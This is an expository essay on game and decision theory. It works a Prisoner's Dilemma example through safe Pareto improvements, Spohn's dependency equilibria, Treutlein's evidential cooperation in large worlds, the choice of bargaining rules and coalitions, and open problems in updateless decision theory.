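Changing a representative's goals is hard to verify, especially when the representative is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead considers promises that others can check by watching what the players do. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can announce its claim or send its navy. Each country gets 2 if both make announcements and −10 if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

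The countries agree to write down their choices first and let the result determine what they do. Under the paper's formula, each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The country that would have won still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and if both choose to announce, each gets 3.2. If both choose the navy, each gets −4. They can arrange this by tossing a coin to decide between joint announcements and war. The paper's table lists −5.5 here, which doesn't match its formula.

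Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change either country's preferences over the four results. If the countries then make the same choices as before, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to decide which should give way. The argument also assumes that neither country would have chosen a strictly dominated strategy in the original game.

If we make the same assumptions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect by default. Every outcome strictly inside the bargaining range is then a safe improvement, because it gives both players more than 1. Row would like to replace mutual defection with (5.4, 3), while Column would like (5, 5). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements, and in the running example it is the same as the original bargaining problem.

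## Whether correlation between the agents settles the split

If Column cooperates for certain and Row cooperates with probability 0.6, Row gets 5.4 and Column gets 3. Column can refuse these terms only if it knows that Row is demanding them, and agents in distant parts of the universe can't exchange offers or read each other's programs. Row's only reason to take less is that its own choice may be evidence about Column's. Whether this rules out unequal terms depends on whether the evidence is about Column's move, its probability of cooperating, or the fairness rule it follows.

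### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defines an equilibrium for players whose moves are correlated. A joint distribution gives a probability to each pair of moves. Each player calculates the expected payoff of each of their own moves conditional on making it, taking account of what the move indicates about the other player. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every move with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff for the player who makes it.

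A conditional payoff is undefined if the move it is conditioned on has probability zero. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach the equilibrium and give every pair of moves positive probability, and he compares the limits of the conditional payoffs. In the running example, mutual cooperation might have probability 0.99, then 0.999, and so on, with nearly all the rest going to mutual defection. A player who defects then almost certainly faces a defector and expects about 1, while a player who cooperates expects about 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because every Nash equilibrium is.

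Robert Aumann's older concept of correlated equilibrium also allows the players' moves to depend on each other. But it requires that neither player would gain by changing their move while their expectations about the other player stayed the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator would always gain from such a change, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

### Correlated moves

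As before, Row does better by cooperating if this raises the probability that Column cooperates by more than 0.2. Row can mix only if the two moves are equally good, so the increase must be exactly 0.2.

This condition fails at every unequal point in the bargaining range. If Column is certain to cooperate whatever Row does, Row expects 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting, so Row can't mix. Row can't always defect either, since Column would then get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by defecting. The same holds with the roles reversed, so mutual cooperation is the only efficient dependency equilibrium.

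Unequal dependency equilibria exist, but they are inefficient. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1/6, both defect with probability 1/6, and Row alone defects with probability 4/6. Row then expects 5 from either move, and Column expects 1 from either move. Compared with mutual cooperation, Column loses 4 and Row gains nothing. No dependency equilibrium gives Row more than 5. If Row ever cooperates, its overall payoff equals its conditional payoff from cooperating, which is at most 5. If Row never cooperates, Column defects too, and both get 1.

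Spohn found the same pattern in a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The payoffs in its dependency equilibria form two crossing lines, one from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and the other from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The same calculation for the running example gives lines from (1, 1) to (5, 5) and from (1, 5) to (5, 1).

Correlation between the agents' moves doesn't settle the split in every game. In Spohn's version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. All three outcomes in which somebody gives way are efficient dependency equilibria. In Matching Pennies, a dependency equilibrium can split the winnings in any proportion, even with one player winning every time.

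### Correlated probabilities

Spohn holds that the probabilities in a dependency equilibrium can only meaningfully be read as the players' beliefs about each other. But Row could also choose a probability and let a private die pick its move. Row learns nothing about Column from the roll, because nothing connects the die to Column. Any evidence Row has about Column comes from Row's choice of probability.

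Suppose Row believes that Column will cooperate for certain if Row cooperates with probability exactly 0.6, and will defect otherwise. Row then expects 5.4 from choosing 0.6 and at most 1 from any other choice. Suppose also that Column believes Row will choose 0.6 if Column cooperates for certain, and will defect otherwise. Column then expects 3 from cooperating and at most 1 from anything else. Both players therefore keep to the strategies that give (5.4, 3).

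One joint distribution can support both beliefs. It gives almost all its probability to the expected terms, a small share to mutual defection, and a far smaller share to cases in which one player chooses a different probability and the other defects. As these shares shrink, the conditional payoffs approach the ones above. The same construction supports every point in the bargaining range and inefficient outcomes such as (3, 3). It also works in the asymmetric dilemma, because nobody can get more than 1 against a player who always defects.

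This agrees with the published theorems. Spohn proved that a pair of definite moves is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least what they get in some Nash equilibrium. In the running example, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify. Treutlein extended the result to players who choose from a continuum, such as all the probabilities of cooperating, provided each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players. Row's payoff in the running example is such a sum, with 1 − p from Row and 5q from Column. Neither Spohn nor Treutlein works through this case, but Treutlein's theorem covers it, including the two ends of the range.

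The folk theorems for programs allow nearly the same outcomes. In those theorems, a program that departs from the terms triggers a response written into the other program. Here there is no such response, and the terms hold only because of what each player believes.

Those beliefs may seem contrived, because it is unclear why Row should conclude that Column will defect if Row cooperates with probability 0.61 instead of 0.6. But a milder belief also works. Suppose each player expects the other to fall short of the expected terms by as many percentage points as they do. If Row chooses 0.59, it expects Column to choose 0.99, which gives Row 5.36. If Row chooses 0.61, Column already cooperates with certainty and can't respond by cooperating more, so Row gets 5.39. Row therefore prefers 0.6. If Column cooperates with probability 0.99, it expects 0.59 from Row and gets 2.96 instead of 3. So unequal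 terms can hold even if one player's shortfall is evidence only of an equal shortfall by the other.

| What a player believes | Efficient outcomes this supports in the running example |
|---|---|
| My move is evidence about the other's move | (5, 5) |
| The other will choose the same probability as I do | (5, 5) |
| If I fall short of the expected terms, so will the other | Every point in the bargaining range |

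Superrational players hold the belief in the middle row, which relates the two players' probabilities directly. The belief in the last row instead relates how far each player departs from terms they both already expect. This correlation between departures can keep the terms in place, but it can't explain why the players expected them.

Which kind of evidence matters also depends on whether the agent thinks it is choosing a move or a probability. If Row reconsiders after rolling "cooperate", it still expects Column to cooperate, so it defects. To get 5.4, Row has to treat the probability as its decision and then follow the roll. Updateless decision theory can recommend this because it evaluates whole policies. TDT's rule from the 2009 thread applies to moves, and under it an agent cooperates if doing so makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely. Row therefore defects under this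 rule whenever Column is certain to cooperate, so the unequal terms disappear when both players apply the rule to their moves.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

In Treutlein's model of evidential cooperation in large worlds, each player is a civilisation in a causally separate part of the universe. A player's type specifies its values and what it can do. Each player knows its own type and has beliefs about the others' types. A player's expected payoff is what it does for its own values plus what it expects all the others to do for those values. If there are many others, its own contribution is negligible, and its choice matters to it mainly as evidence of what they do.

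One of his examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with two equally common types of player. A player who defects provides 3 to its own type and nothing to the other, while a player who cooperates provides 2 to each. If everyone makes the same choice and there is one other player, cooperating gives your type 4. Defecting gives it an expected 4.5, because there is a 50% chance that the other player is also your type and provides another 3. With ten other players, cooperating gives your type 22 and defecting gives it an expected 18.

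The gains also depend on how common each player thinks the other type is. Suppose resources have diminishing returns, with payoffs that grow with the square root of the amount spent. Treutlein's formula then gives each type a gain of 41% if each thinks half of the other players have the other type, and about 5% if each thinks only a quarter do.

Treutlein gives three reasons to treat this model as a bargaining problem, even though the agents make no offers. They still need to select a compromise. A well-justified bargaining rule could be a focal point, meaning a solution that people choose because they expect others to find it too. And forming beliefs about a similar agent's choice raises much the same questions as negotiating with an agent you can simulate.

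#### Choosing weights or choosing a rule

An earlier proposal was for all cooperators to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. Treutlein proves that they must all use the same weights to reach an efficient outcome, if payoffs are separable and each player's set of options has a smooth boundary. In the running example, players can use different weights and still reach an efficient outcome, because the efficient outcomes form a sharp corner at (5, 5). If Row's payoff has weight 1, maximising the sum makes both players cooperate for certain whenever Column's payoff has a weight between 0.2 and 5. Row is willing to mix only if that weight is exactly 0.2, but then all probabilities give the same sum, so maximising it doesn't determine which one Row should choose.

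The choice of weights can also leave somebody worse off than without a compromise. In the asymmetric dilemma, equal weights favour (10, 0), which gives Column less than its security level. Treutlein gives an example where somebody also ends up worse off after each player's payoffs are rescaled according to how much they vary. He therefore prefers to choose an outcome directly, using a rule that guarantees everybody at least their disagreement-point payoff.

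Treutlein thinks Nash's rule is a better focal point than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, partly because it has more support from models of actual bargaining. He found more than ten times as many papers linking such models to Nash's rule as to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but he concedes that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and the fact that his rule came first. Nash's rule is also simple enough that other civilisations may well discover it first, and it takes account of how many players share a goal. If two of three players have the same goal and must divide one unit of payoff between that goal and the third player's, Nash's rule gives the shared goal two thirds, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it half.

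The equilibrium theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule. When the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, Nash's outcome is a dependency equilibrium, but so is any other outcome that leaves nobody worse off than at that point. Treutlein acknowledges that dependency equilibria alone do little to narrow down what the agents should expect.

### Correlated fairness rules

The case for Nash's rule therefore also depends on the belief that an agent who adopts a simple and well-supported rule has evidence that similar agents adopt it too. Treutlein describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility and doesn't derive it from any equilibrium analysis. The choice between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule wouldn't matter in the running example, since both select (5, 5).

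In the asymmetric dilemma, the choice of rule matters, and the belief is hard to make precise. Suppose each player thinks the other will adopt whichever rule they adopt themselves, and both choose among equal gains, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Row then chooses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, hoping for 5.51, and Column chooses equal gains, hoping for 4.55, so their rules don't match. No dependency equilibrium is consistent with these beliefs, because none of the three rules is best for both players. Nash's rule would be stable if each player took abandoning it as evidence that the other would defect, but the corresponding belief would make either of the other rules stable too.

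The players could avoid this conflict by choosing a rule before they know their roles, since they would then face the same decision. But if each role were equally likely, they would want the highest average payoff of the two roles, which within the bargaining range is at (8.8, 1). This also assumes that each player values the payoffs of both roles on the same scale, and humanity and the paperclip machine have no common scale.

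### Who takes part in the compromise

With more than two agents, it is also unclear who must agree to a compromise. In a bargaining model, either everybody accepts the deal or nobody does. But in a large universe, some agents could compromise among themselves and ignore the rest.

Treutlein gives an example with three players who each get 3 if everyone pursues only their own goals. Players 1 and 2 can help each other a lot, while player 3 can do little for either of them. Nash's rule gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating without player 3, so they have no reason to stay in the larger compromise. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable, meaning no group could make all its members better off by leaving.

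Sometimes no stable compromise gives everybody at least their Nash equilibrium payoff. In another example, the equilibrium payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but this leaves player 3 with only 5. Player 3 won't accept less than 15 and the other two won't accept less than 8 each, but no compromise gives all three that much. Treutlein takes this as strong evidence against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point.

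He instead starts from what each player could get if the others formed whatever groups they liked and compromised efficiently within them, without making threats. He proves that some outcome is always stable against such groups when payoffs are separable. In the running example, this method still gives mutual defection as the disagreement point, so it doesn't help two players choose their terms.

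Threats remain a problem even though the players can't communicate them. In another of Treutlein's examples, both players get 3 in a Nash equilibrium, but Nash's rule gives one of them only 2.5 when the players' best threats set the disagreement point. The bargaining outcome is still a dependency equilibrium, because a player may believe that refusing it is evidence of a worse outcome. Treutlein suspects that threats should matter less here than in ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the question open.

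### How similar the agents have to be

All these results take the correlation as given. Spohn at first dismissed dependency equilibria as nonsense, because each player's choice seems to depend causally on the other's. He later tried to make causal sense of them by including the agent's own decisions in the agent's causal model. As Treutlein reads him, earlier interactions between the players can be a common cause of their choices. Distant civilisations have never interacted, so the correlation between their choices has to come from similar ways of deciding.

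Commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* disagreed about how much similarity this takes. Wei Dai argued that two people who each design an AI decide independently, so both would make their AIs defect. He thought ending up with the same decision theory wasn't enough if neither AI could prove what its source code was. One commenter pointed out in reply that he was using one argument to predict both designers' decisions, which already treats those decisions as related. Another thought that just knowing the other player exists creates some dependence, though perhaps too little to be useful. Even if shared reasoning creates enough dependence for cooperation, it may show only that Column will cooperate, not whether Column expects 5 or 3 in return.

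Treutlein leaves open which agents count as similar enough, and whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference from "I choose Nash's rule" to "others choose it too". He also sees a circularity. An agent is supposed to form beliefs about what others do given each of its options, and then choose. But a similar agent is doing the same, and its choice may depend on how the first agent has committed to respond. The first agent therefore has to make some of its choices while still forming those beliefs. Commitment races and the first-mover problem can then arise even between agents that never communicate.

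Wei Dai was still pessimistic in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track, and thought its main achievement might be revealing how many problems there were. His list of problems included commitment races, since it wasn't clear how to make agents updateless about logical facts, and the three-player game in which a causal agent does better than the TDT agents around it. He also noted that updateless decision theory assumes an agent can inspect its own source code, which makes its correlations with other agents a well-defined mathematical question, but humans can't inspect theirs. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems, and most were wide open.

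One of these problems, how to define what would be true if an agent chose differently, bears directly on unequal terms. If Row considers cooperating with probability 0.6, it needs to know whether Column would then cooperate with certainty, giving Row 5.4, or also choose 0.6, giving Row 3.4.
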